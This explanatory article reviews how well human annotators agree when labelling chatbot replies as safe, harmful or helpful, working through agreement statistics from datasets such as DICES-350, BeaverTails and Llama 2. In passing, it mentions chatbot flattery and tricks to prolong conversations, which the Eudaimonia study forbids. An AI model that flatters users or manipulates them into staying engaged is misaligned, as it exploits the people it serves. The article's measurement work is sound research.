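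Annotators for DICES-350 read each conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and a policy on polarising topics and endorsements. A reply could therefore be labelled unsafe for helping someone hurt a neighbour or for endorsing a brand of shoes. The researchers combined each annotator's 16 answers into one overall label, which was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if all 16 were "no".

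Just over 60% of the 36,400 overall labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Prabhakaran and colleagues later found that alpha within racial and ethnic groups ranged from 0.145 among Asian and White annotators to 0.215 among Latine annotators (people of Latin American background). Agreement between each group and everyone else, on a similar measure, ranged from 0.159 to 0.189. These results imply an alpha of about 0.17 for the whole pool.

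The raw agreement follows from that alpha and the label shares by a short calculation:

Pe = 0.61² + 0.33² + 0.06² ≈ 0.48

Po = 0.48 + 0.17 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.57

Two randomly chosen annotators would therefore give the same overall label to about 56% or 57% of the conversations, depending on how the shares are rounded, compared with the 48% expected by chance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues report much higher agreement on their other measures than on alpha. Within each racial group, for example, between 66% and 74% of annotators chose the most popular label on an average conversation. The researchers suggest that alpha may correct too heavily for the two-to-one ratio of safe to unsafe labels, and that a large pool of annotators has more pairs of people who can disagree.

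The first worry hardly applies to these data. A two-to-one ratio is a mild imbalance, and the chance agreement of 48% is no higher than the 50% expected for a yes-or-no question with an even split. A larger number of pairs doesn't lower alpha by itself either. The share choosing the most popular label looks high partly because about 61% would choose "safe" even if everyone answered at random in the overall proportions.

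Alpha can be this low even when the overall verdict is stable, as in the study of German refugee tweets. With an alpha of 0.17, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.96 between the averages of two pools of 104 annotators. For two groups of three, the usual size, it gives only 0.38. These figures are approximate, because the formula assumes a correlation and alpha for three unordered labels isn't exactly that. But they show why a dataset with three annotators per conversation can contain labels that another three would often change.

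### One "yes" among sixteen

Part of the disagreement in DICES may come from the rule that one "yes" makes a conversation unsafe. Suppose a conversation is harmless, and an annotator mistakenly answers "yes" to each question 3% of the time, independently of the other questions. The chance of answering all 16 questions correctly is 0.97^16, or about 61%, so the overall label will be "unsafe" about 39% of the time.

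Two such annotators would agree on 94% of the individual questions but on only 53% of the overall labels. Even if they slipped on only 1% of the questions, each would call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

This example illustrates the rule but can't show how many of the "unsafe" labels in DICES were mistakes. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a tired annotator makes several in a row or a confusing reply gets a "yes" on two related questions. Clustered mistakes make fewer overall labels wrong than the same number of scattered mistakes would. The rule can also raise agreement. If one annotator files a racist joke under harmful content and another files it under unfair bias, they disagree on two questions, but both of their overall labels are "unsafe".

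Still, the annotators worked quickly enough that mistakes were likely. They spent a median of 120 seconds on each conversation, or seven and a half seconds per question even if reading took no time. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from annotator error, poor task design and unclear items.

### Experts found more conversations unsafe

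DICES-350 also has an expert label for every conversation. One trust and safety specialist set it, and a pool of five specialists then verified it. These specialists write the guidelines for annotators and oversee safety evaluations. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse.

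Stray "yes" answers can't explain this gap, because they would make the crowd call too many conversations unsafe, and the crowd's rate was 26 percentage points lower than the experts'. The crowd's result is also unlikely to be due to who happened to take part, because an average over 104 people should be stable.

The voting rule could account for some of the gap. If 45% of annotators find a reply unsafe, the majority label is still "safe", although a company might not want to release a chatbot that alarms nearly half its users. Experts may also have recognised policy breaches that annotators missed, such as an endorsement buried in a friendly answer, or applied the policy more strictly than most people would. The labels alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. They also provide little evidence of how much the experts agree with each other, because the five specialists were checking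 an existing label rather than labelling from scratch.

Both comparisons use conversations chosen to be difficult. The researchers balanced the sample between conversations that earlier work had labelled safe and those it had labelled unsafe. Experts considered more than 40% of the conversations benign, and the rest were split evenly between debatable, moderate and extreme harm. The figures may not hold for ordinary use, where most replies are harmless.

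### Small teams, from 2021 to 2024

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement on a related question. Anthropic hired 324 crowd workers for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They held nearly 39,000 conversations with chatbots and rated from 0 to 4 how well each attack had worked. For 1,000 of these conversations, three other people used the same scale to rate how successful the attacker had been at making the chatbot say something bad.

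Ganguli and colleagues describe their results as "poor to fair agreement". Fleiss's kappa for the four ratings, the attacker's and the three reviewers', was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when they counted ratings of 3 and 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

The scale explains much of the first rise. Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it treats a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, which the two-way split removes. Attackers may have rated differently because they knew what they had been trying to get. The researchers also did not know whether their crowd workers had the knowledge to judge the answers when some attackers asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Two reviewers could agree that the subject was dangerous but differ over whether a useless recipe counted as a successful attack.

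*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) also used a five-point scale, for replies to sensitive questions in Japanese. Scores of 1 and 2 meant a reply was unsafe, and 3 to 5 meant it was safe and increasingly useful. The three annotators' scores had pairwise correlations of 0.67 to 0.70. Correlation doesn't measure consistent differences in severity. If one annotator always scored a point lower than another, their correlation would be 1, even though they would disagree about whether many replies were safe. These correlations also include agreement about usefulness, so they aren't comparable with a kappa for safety.

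Agreement was lower for DiaSafety, a dataset of replies that seem harmless until one reads what came before. "I think so", for example, becomes unsafe when it follows a racist remark. Three crowd workers judged each exchange in three of the dataset's categories, and an automatic classifier labelled two more. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports an overall kappa of 0.37 for the human labels, with 0.50 for replies that offend the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for replies that ignore a risk to the user's health, such as telling someone who mentions suicide that it is a good option.

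Sun and colleagues removed every reply that was plainly unsafe out of context, and these are the cases that people find easiest. This selection explains the low values better than label skew, which can't be the reason because each of those categories had a fairly even mix of safe and unsafe replies. Sun and colleagues also left out a category for opinions on sensitive topics because they thought its definition was too subjective. Including it might well have lowered the overall figure.

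Two later projects reached agreement of about 0.5. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to play a speaker who says troubling things, such as that they won't get treatment for their sick child. Three annotators decided whether the speaker's remarks were casual, needed caution or needed a human to intervene, with an alpha of 0.49. These labels describe what a responsible chatbot should do next, which may be easier to agree on than whether a sentence is unsafe. In *A Benchmark for Understanding Dialogue Safety in Mental Health Support* (2023), three trained annotators with counselling experience sorted dialogues into eight categories with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.52. Some of this agreement came from discussing their differences, which they did whenever kappa for a batch fell below 0.4.

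*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) offers a better comparison because the same annotators answered three questions about the same items. Three people judged 1,725 pairs of prompts and replies on whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the chatbot had refused. Fleiss's kappa was 0.55 for the prompt, 0.50 for the reply and 0.72 for refusal. Annotators can usually see a refusal in the words of the reply, but to judge harm they have to imagine what somebody might do with it.

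### Higher figures in 2025 and 2026

In *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of Arabic chatbots, two annotators labelled 1,440 replies. They agreed on safety for 85.8% of the replies and on refusal for 90.8%, so raw agreement was again higher for refusal. But Cohen's kappa was higher for safety (0.714) than for refusal (0.669). These figures imply that chance agreement was higher for refusal (about 72%) than for safety (about 50%), because the refusal labels were more skewed. Adding a third class to the safety label reduced kappa to 0.598.

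Two other projects report similar or higher agreement. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a written safety policy from the industry group MLCommons to nine sets of replies, and their Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.786. They agreed on every reply in two of the sets, but kappa was 0.475 on the set from an attack method called Puzzler.

Two annotators labelled *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a dataset that combines images and text, by choosing whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse a request or an answer. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. The published counts for each label imply a kappa between about 0.74 and 0.77, which is high for four options. *Guarding with Judgment* and *SalamahBench* each used only two annotators, so neither can show how a different pair would have labelled the same items.

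*Aegis2.0* (2025) reports about 74% agreement among its annotators. At least three from a team of 12 labelled each dialogue. If the figure is raw agreement, it can't be compared with the kappas from other projects.

In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. They wrote a code that forbids specific behaviour, such as flattering users, claiming to have a body or hobbies, or using tricks to prolong the conversation. Annotators answered one of the narrowest questions, which was only whether a reply broke one named rule. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled 30 replies. The pairs agreed on 80 of the 90 replies (88.9%), with a kappa of 0.76.

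That kappa is based on only 90 replies, though, so its rough 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.62 to 0.90. Even the lower end is well above the values from DICES and DiaSafety. Kappa for the separate pairs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, but with 30 replies each, a few changed answers could produce that spread.

| Source | What annotators decided | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
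| Aroyo and colleagues, with alphas from Prabhakaran and colleagues | Safe, unsafe or unsure, from 16 questions | 104 | alpha about 0.17 |
| Sun and colleagues | Reply safe or unsafe in context | 3 | kappa 0.37 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Attack successful, 0 to 4 | 4 | Fleiss's kappa 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Attack successful or not | 4 (3 without the attacker) | Fleiss's kappa 0.49 (0.55) |
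| Kim and colleagues | Casual, needs caution or needs intervention | 3 | alpha 0.49 |
| Rao and colleagues | Reply harmful or not | 3 | Fleiss's kappa 0.50 |
| *SalamahBench* | Reply safe or unsafe | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.71 |
| *CourtGuard* | Reply safe or unsafe under a written policy | 3 | Fleiss's kappa 0.79 |
| Huang and colleagues | Reply breaks one named rule or not | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.76 |

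### Why narrow questions produce more agreement

To label the chatbot's reply about leftover antibiotics as safe or unsafe, annotators must decide how ill the user might be and how much risk is too much, and two careful people can disagree about either. To decide whether the reply gives a dose for a prescription drug, they only have to read it. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, replaces the broad question about safety with several specific ones that annotators can answer by reading the reply.

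Narrow criteria also limit the effect of an annotator's mistake. A mistaken "yes" in *Eudaimonia* affects only the answer to one question, whereas under the rule in DICES it changes the safety label for the whole conversation.

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote or revised a rubric for each conversation, with an average of about ten criteria, each naming one behaviour that the reply either showed or didn't. Three clinicians then independently checked replies from 75 conversations against these criteria. Cohen's kappa between pairs was 0.64, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.69. When clinicians instead gave each turn a safety label, they agreed too little for the researchers to use the labels. Because both results come from one project, they are stronger evidence for asking narrow questions than a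 comparison of separate datasets would be.

Annotators can interpret even a short criterion differently. The clinicians agreed only 75.1% of the time on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress, the lowest rate among seven groups of criteria. Rein and colleagues traced this to the rubric not specifying whether the reply had to name the distress. Some clinicians wanted it to, while others accepted a reply that showed understanding without naming it. Another sentence in the rubric could settle this. In *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), a study of simulated talks between parents and teenagers, two researchers marking communication mistakes began with a kappa of 0.28 and reached 0.70 on new dialogues after writing definitions together. Each figure is based on only 12 dialogues, and discussing the first batch may have helped as much as the definitions did.

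Expertise and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement when each criterion requires an overall judgment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists with similar training the same instructions and rubric for scoring 360 chatbot replies to people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists rated eight general aspects of safety and quality on five-point scales. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match perfectly and close to 0 when they have little in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm.

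Other clinicians have agreed only slightly more. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was at particular turns, and the intraclass correlation was 0.31. In an early trial described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. Pairs agreed 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk and 36% of the time on whether it had acted properly. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to limited training with the rubric. Chance alone would produce about 28% agreement if ratings were spread as they were in the later validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026).

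Narrow questions may produce higher agreement partly because of the items researchers pair with them. Huang and colleagues chose user messages that were likely to draw out the behaviour in question, so both answers were common, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. *BabelSafe* (2026) gave annotators one relevant rule for each reply but deliberately used borderline replies, and their answers matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time. A language model wrote those labels, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between people. The majority answer of ten annotators matched the label on 82.7% of the replies, which suggests that many individual answers were unstable even when annotators had the rule.

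Narrow questions also leave some of the disputed judgments to whoever writes the rubric. In *DistressBench*, the clinician who wrote a conversation's criteria also weighted each one from 1 to 20, and the other clinicians checked only whether a reply met them. They could agree on whether a reply met every criterion and still think the list had left out the most important thing. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their scores track clinicians' overall judgment of a reply. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots that talk to adolescents, ten clinicians had two rounds of calibration and a criterion-by-criterion form but still found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety.

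## Do people agree less about harm than about helpfulness?

People may agree less about harm than about helpfulness, but the most direct measurements show only a small gap, and other studies have found the opposite. None of these studies is a fully fair test. In a large dataset from Peking University, annotators agreed 1.5 percentage points less often on which of two chatbot replies was more harmless than on which was more helpful. In a related project, the gap was 2.5 points. Meta reported much higher agreement on safety than on helpfulness for its Llama 2 chatbot, but the statistic it used gives high values whenever unsafe replies are rare.

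### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use the same annotators, replies, scale and agreement statistic for both labels. Annotators would judge harm independently of helpfulness, and the replies would vary in both. Nearly everyone will agree that a pancake recipe is harmless, but some will think it's a poor recipe, so a sample of recipes would make harm look easier to agree on.

Researchers could come close to testing this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of replies. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair. Each chose the better reply overall, as well as the more helpful, the more truthful and the more harmless one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses these separate choices to study how people arrive at an overall choice, by replacing one annotator's answers with the average of the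 other three's. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref's overall choices. An alpha for each separate choice would be a much better test, though many of the harmlessness comparisons are probably ties because ordinary requests offer little opportunity for harm.

### BeaverTails and its relatives

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a fair test in *BeaverTails*. They took provocative questions, many from the red-teaming conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected, and had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, write several answers to each. More than 70 crowd workers with a college education then labelled the answers in two stages. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if none applied. Then they saw all the answers to one question, with the safety labels attached, and ranked them once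 for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

The annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, 62.39% of the helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of the harmlessness preferences. The safety figure comes from a different task, so it doesn't prove that people agree more about safety than about helpfulness. For a safety label, an annotator compares one answer with a fixed standard, which many answers plainly pass or fail. For a preference label, the annotator chooses between two answers that the same model wrote to the same question. If one answer tells a shoplifter to hide goods in a pram and another suggests a large coat, two annotators can agree that both are unsafe and still disagree about which is worse.

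Chance agreement doesn't explain the difference. About 55% of the safety labels were "unsafe", so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 51% of the time. If the preference figures count pairs of answers and ties are few, random choices would agree about 50% of the time. The kappas are then roughly 0.63 for the safety label, 0.25 for helpfulness preferences and 0.22 for harmlessness preferences. Agreement on which answer was more harmless was about 21 percentage points lower than agreement on whether a single answer was safe, but only 1.5 points lower than agreement on which answer was more helpful.

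The two preference labels make a better comparison because the same people ranked the same answers in the same way. But Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one for harmlessness, with no such rule for helpfulness. When a pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer, any two annotators who saw the same safety labels should therefore have agreed on the harmlessness ranking.

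Suppose such mixed pairs made up a fifth of the comparisons and annotators always agreed on them. Their agreement on the remaining pairs, a, would follow from

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × a = 0.6091

which gives a = 0.51, hardly better than tossing a coin. On that reading, annotators who ranked freely would have agreed much less about harmlessness than the published figure suggests, and the gap with helpfulness would be wider than 1.5 points.

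That reading may not fit the figures, though. With 55% of labels unsafe, about 49% of randomly matched answers would form mixed pairs. The real share is probably lower, because answers to the same question are more alike, but if it were above about 22%, agreement on the other pairs would have to be below 50%, which is worse than chance. Perhaps annotators did not always rank from the same safety labels. Each answer received an average of 3.34 safety labels from different people, and annotators could flag a label they thought was wrong and rank by their own view. If two annotators worked from different labels, the rule would have forced them to disagree. The rule could therefore have raised or lowered agreement on harmlessness, so the 60.91% does not reliably show how much people would agree if they ranked freely.

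The written instructions also made the two rankings more similar. Annotators ranking helpfulness had to ignore safety and correctness and ask only whether an answer gave the person what they wanted, so a detailed plan for a crime counted as more helpful than a vague one. In the harmlessness ranking, a flat refusal counted as safe, but an answer with advice, facts or moral guidance counted as safer. An annotator ranking two safe answers was therefore partly judging how good the advice was, which is close to judging helpfulness.

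*Safe RLHF* (2023), a sibling project of BeaverTails, reports a similar gap, with 69.00% agreement on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If chance agreement is 50%, those rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.38 and 0.33. Crowd workers also gave single overall preferences on answers from the project's first round, and they agreed only 61.65% of the time. Two people can agree that one reply about leftover antibiotics is more useful and the other is less risky, but still choose differently because one person cares more about the risk. Some of the disagreement that people attribute to harm may be about how to weigh harm against help, and an overall preference label can't separate these two kinds of disagreement.

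Researchers on the same project trained one program to predict the helpfulness preferences and another to predict the harmlessness preferences. With data from all three rounds of the project combined, the programs were right 73.95% and 70.44% of the time respectively. Inconsistent labels are harder to predict, so this fits with people agreeing slightly less about harm. But in the second round, the harmlessness program did marginally better (76.07% against 75.73%). A program's accuracy also depends on how well it learns, so these results are weak, indirect evidence about the annotators.

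A later dataset from the same university has both kinds of label but adds little to the comparison. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report that having 28 annotators work with an AI system made the labels much more consistent. Some of that consistency comes from the AI, so it can't show how much people agree with each other.

### Studies that found more agreement on safety

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports higher agreement on safety than on helpfulness, measured with Gwet's AC2 and three annotators per item. For helpfulness, annotators compared replies from two chatbots on a seven-point scale, and AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the pair of chatbots. For safety, they rated single replies to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 to 5, and AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch. It averaged 0.92 for replies from Llama 2-Chat,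 Meta's own chatbot. Touvron and colleagues describe overall helpfulness as a highly subjective judgment, on which they would expect lower agreement than on more objective tasks.

The prompts, scales and tasks were different. Annotators compared two replies for helpfulness but rated one reply at a time for safety. The safety scale also included helpfulness. Ratings of 1 and 2 meant that a reply broke a safety rule. If it broke none, annotators chose between 3, 4 and 5 by how helpful it was. The safety AC2 therefore partly measures agreement on helpfulness.

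A low violation rate makes the safety figures hard to interpret. By majority vote, annotators found violations in 4.45% of the replies from one version of Llama 2-Chat. Suppose two annotators each marked 4.45% of replies as violations completely at random. They would agree on 91.5% of them, and their AC1 would be

(0.915 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.085) ≈ 0.91

This is almost the same as the published average of 0.92, although these two annotators would have no shared idea of what a violation is. If they each marked 30% of replies at random, their AC1 would be only 0.28. AC2 also accounts for how far apart two ratings are, so the calculation doesn't reproduce Meta's figures. But it shows that a value near 0.9 is possible with very little agreement about which replies are unsafe. Consistent with this, Touvron and colleagues found that AC2 was lower for chatbots that often broke the rules, such as Vicuna,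 and higher for those that rarely did.

Their helpfulness figures varied in a similar way. AC2 was near the top of its range when one chatbot was clearly better, because most ratings then fell on the same side of the scale, and near the bottom when the two were evenly matched. So both sets of figures depend heavily on how lopsided the ratings were, and the safety ratings were probably more lopsided.

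More recent harm ratings show how far AC2 and alpha can differ. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports raw agreement, alpha and AC2 on the harmfulness of replies from each of several AI models. For GPT-4o, raw agreement was 79.27%, and both corrected measures were high (alpha 0.936, AC2 0.948). In another case, AC2 was high but alpha was low. Without alpha or the frequency of each rating, readers can't tell which of these cases the Llama 2 figures resemble.

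*Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) meets more of the conditions for a fair test, because the same three experts judged the same chatbot replies on the same scale, as adequate or inadequate. They agreed on 98.84% of the safety judgments, 96.53% of the helpfulness judgments and 91.57% of those on guidance, which concerned the direction a reply gave to the conversation. But these are raw rates, and the order could change after correction for chance. In a hypothetical case where 1% of the safety judgments and 10% of the helpfulness judgments were "inadequate", kappa for a pair of experts would be about 0.41 for safety and 0.81 for helpfulness.

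The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues used one rubric for both safety and quality, and they agreed poorly on all eight factors. On one factor, alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. Agreement this poor on every factor leaves little room for a large gap between harm and helpfulness.

| Source | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on harm | Main obstacle to a comparison |
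|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | 62.39% | 60.91% | Safety labels partly fixed the harmlessness ranking |
| *Safe RLHF* | 69.00% | 66.53% | Raw agreement only |
| Touvron and colleagues | AC2 0.37–0.55 | AC2 0.70–0.95 | Different tasks and scales; few violations |
| *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* | 96.53% | 98.84% | Raw agreement only; skew could reverse the order |

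### Whose agreement the 63% measures

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers chose the same chatbot reply as crowd workers about 63% of the time on average. People could also mistake this figure for evidence about harm. It does not measure how often crowd workers agreed with each other.

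The figure also doesn't separate harm from helpfulness, because it is based on about 320 comparisons from a test set that mixed the two. The data behind that test set contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so more than two thirds of a random sample would be about helpfulness. With 320 comparisons, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their preference model, a program trained to predict the crowd workers' choices, scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

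The researchers called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. They had checked how well the workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, but had chosen not to select workers by how well they agreed with the researchers. That may have made the conversations more interesting but the labels less consistent.

Even separate agreement rates for the two halves of this dataset would not allow a fair comparison. In the helpfulness task, people asked for ordinary assistance and picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the worse reply. The conversations had little in common, so a gap in agreement could come from the topics as easily as from the question people were asked.

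### Agreement on helpfulness alone

Helpfulness labels can be as inconsistent as harm labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a dataset in which about 1,000 annotators rated replies for helpfulness and other qualities on five-point scales. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465 and rose to 0.706 as the researchers tightened the process; the final figure was 0.791. *Diverging Preferences* reports only 0.389 for the same dataset, and found that annotators preferred different replies in 24% of the examples. The two kappas probably differ because the calculations included different annotations.

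*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) confirms that the researchers kept unsafe content out of the collection, so this disagreement can't be about harm. The dataset therefore can't show whether people agree less about harm than about helpfulness.

In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared each pair of replies, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most with each other. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers from training data, but it also removes honest minority views, and any agreement rate for the remaining labels will be higher than the rate among the original annotators.

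Comparisons between separate datasets can therefore support either answer. The 0.79 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is well above the alpha of about 0.17 for the DICES conversations, which suggests that people agree far less about harm. But three annotators using a written safety policy in *CourtGuard* also reached 0.79, well above the 0.389 for helpfulness, which suggests the opposite.

### Possible reasons for a gap

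If there is a gap, one proposed reason is that harm labels apply a threshold to a rare event. Rarity does affect agreement statistics. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had people label tweets in several languages for scams and adult content, among other things. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. The paper attributes the low kappa for scams to their being both rarer and harder to recognise. Rarity alone could produce a difference that large. If raw agreement were exactly 97%, kappa would be about 0.23 for a label applied to 2% of tweets and 0.71 for one applied to 5.5%.

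This can't explain the gap in BeaverTails, however, because its safe and unsafe labels were almost evenly split. It also applies to kappa and alpha but not to AC2, which tends to rise when violations are rare, as it did for Llama 2. The same judgments may therefore make a harm label look less reliable than a helpfulness label under one measure and more reliable under another.

Two people might rank replies from mildest to worst in the same order but disagree on the labels because they draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The study of German refugee tweets fits this idea, since groups of annotators ranked the tweets similarly although individuals often disagreed about whether a tweet was hate speech. But BeaverTails collected both labels and rankings, and its annotators agreed much more on the labels. This doesn't rule the idea out, because the answers they ranked were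 often nearly alike. A better test would be to have people rank replies that differ widely in severity and then label them.

A second proposal is that people agree less about harm because they have to guess what a reply would lead to. For *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators predicted how much offline harm a social media post could cause. Agreement was 0.25 in a first round of about 500 posts, and 0.53 in a second round, after the researchers merged overlapping categories and clarified the guidelines. The task is clearly hard, but the annotators did not also answer an easier question about the same posts, so the study can't show that guessing caused the disagreement. In *WildGuard*, annotators agreed more on whether a chatbot had refused than on whether its reply was harmful, which fits the proposal better. But judging helpfulness requires guesses too. To judge a plan for paying off debts,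 an annotator has to guess whether the person would follow it. It is plausible that harm requires harder guesses than helpfulness, but this is still a conjecture.

Refusals can be hard to label because a reply that declines to answer is safe in one sense but may also count as a failure. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three researchers sorted 1,000 replies to programming requests by how harmful they were. Some of their disagreements were about how much help a reply had to contain before it counted as harmless instead of as a refusal. Their overall alpha was still 0.95, after they had discussed the labels and worked through examples. This suggests that a small team can limit the effect of this ambiguity by agreeing on definitions in advance, but how much the ambiguity lowers agreement in a large crowd is unknown.

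For Anthropic's dataset, Bai and colleagues deliberately gave no such definitions and let crowd workers judge "helpful" and "harmless" by intuition, hoping for more varied data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) later examined about 4,200 conversations that workers had chosen as the more harmless of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

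The workers also had widely different ideas of what counted as a harmful conversation. Some tried to draw the chatbot into violent crime, while others asked what it would write with alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues drew up their three categories after reading 400 conversations, then labelled the larger sample themselves. Their audit is good evidence that the harmlessness labels mix several different things. But it did not measure agreement between the original workers, so it can't show how much the missing definition lowered that agreement.

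A missing definition of harm doesn't obviously explain any gap in agreement between harm and helpfulness, because Bai and colleagues defined neither term. The workers judging helpfulness had somewhat more guidance, including a reminder that lying isn't helpful, but they too relied mainly on their own judgment. BeaverTails gave written instructions for both rankings, and a small gap remained. To test this explanation, researchers would have to give some annotators a definition of harm and others a definition of helpfulness, then see which definition raised agreement more.

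The last proposal is that people can often check whether a reply is helpful, for example by running a program or looking up a date. But annotators don't always check. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowd workers to verify facts, and found that they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. BeaverTails told annotators to ignore correctness when they ranked replies for helpfulness, which removed this possible advantage. If facts make helpfulness easier to agree on, the BeaverTails figures would understate the gap in agreement for ordinary requests.

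Even experts may disagree about facts. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated 288 answers to patients' questions, half from a chatbot and half from clinicians. The intraclass correlation for a single clinician's rating was lowest for clinical accuracy, at 0.087, and highest for empathy and for how easily a patient could act on the answer, at 0.324 each. If factual questions were easier to judge, we would expect the reverse. The correlation for accuracy may be low partly because most of the answers were accurate, since this statistic falls when the answers differ little.

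Diabetes advice is harder to judge than arithmetic or code, where a test can show whether an answer is correct. Annotators may well agree more when answers can be checked, but these studies don't test that directly. A study could do so by having two groups of annotators rate the same programs for helpfulness and letting only one group run them.

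## How much of the disagreement comes from the instructions?

Instructions can account for most of the disagreement between annotators, at least about hate speech. In the clearest experiment, people who followed detailed written rules disagreed roughly a quarter as often as people who gave their own opinion. A short definition made almost no difference. But detailed rules also change which texts count as harmful, and someone has to decide what the rules should be.

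### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own opinions, as a sociologist would to study what different people find hateful. In prescriptive annotation, annotators set their opinions aside and apply a written rule, as a company needs when it trains a filter to enforce its content policy. Such a policy may be very long. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

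In a prescriptive project, a low kappa is a sign that either the annotators misapplied the rule or the rule didn't cover the items. In a descriptive project, it may be the main finding, because people differ in their judgments. Kappa is then a poor measure of the dataset's quality, although careless mistakes will lower it too.

Many projects never choose between having annotators apply written criteria and asking for their personal judgment. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found two that fitted neither approach. One gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, but some required personal judgment, such as whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. The other was a widely used collection of tweets that Davidson and co-authors published in 2017. Its annotators had a brief definition and a paragraph of explanation, but they also had to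 judge the writer's intent. With instructions like these, some annotators may follow the written criteria while others rely on instinct, and both groups will think they have done what the researchers asked.

### The same tweets under different instructions

Röttger and colleagues used 200 difficult tweets from the Davidson collection to test the effect of instructions. Three earlier annotators had split two to one on every tweet, with a majority for "hateful" on 100 and for "not hateful" on the other 100. The researchers recruited 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same tweets in the same order.

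| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One sentence | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Detailed rules | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

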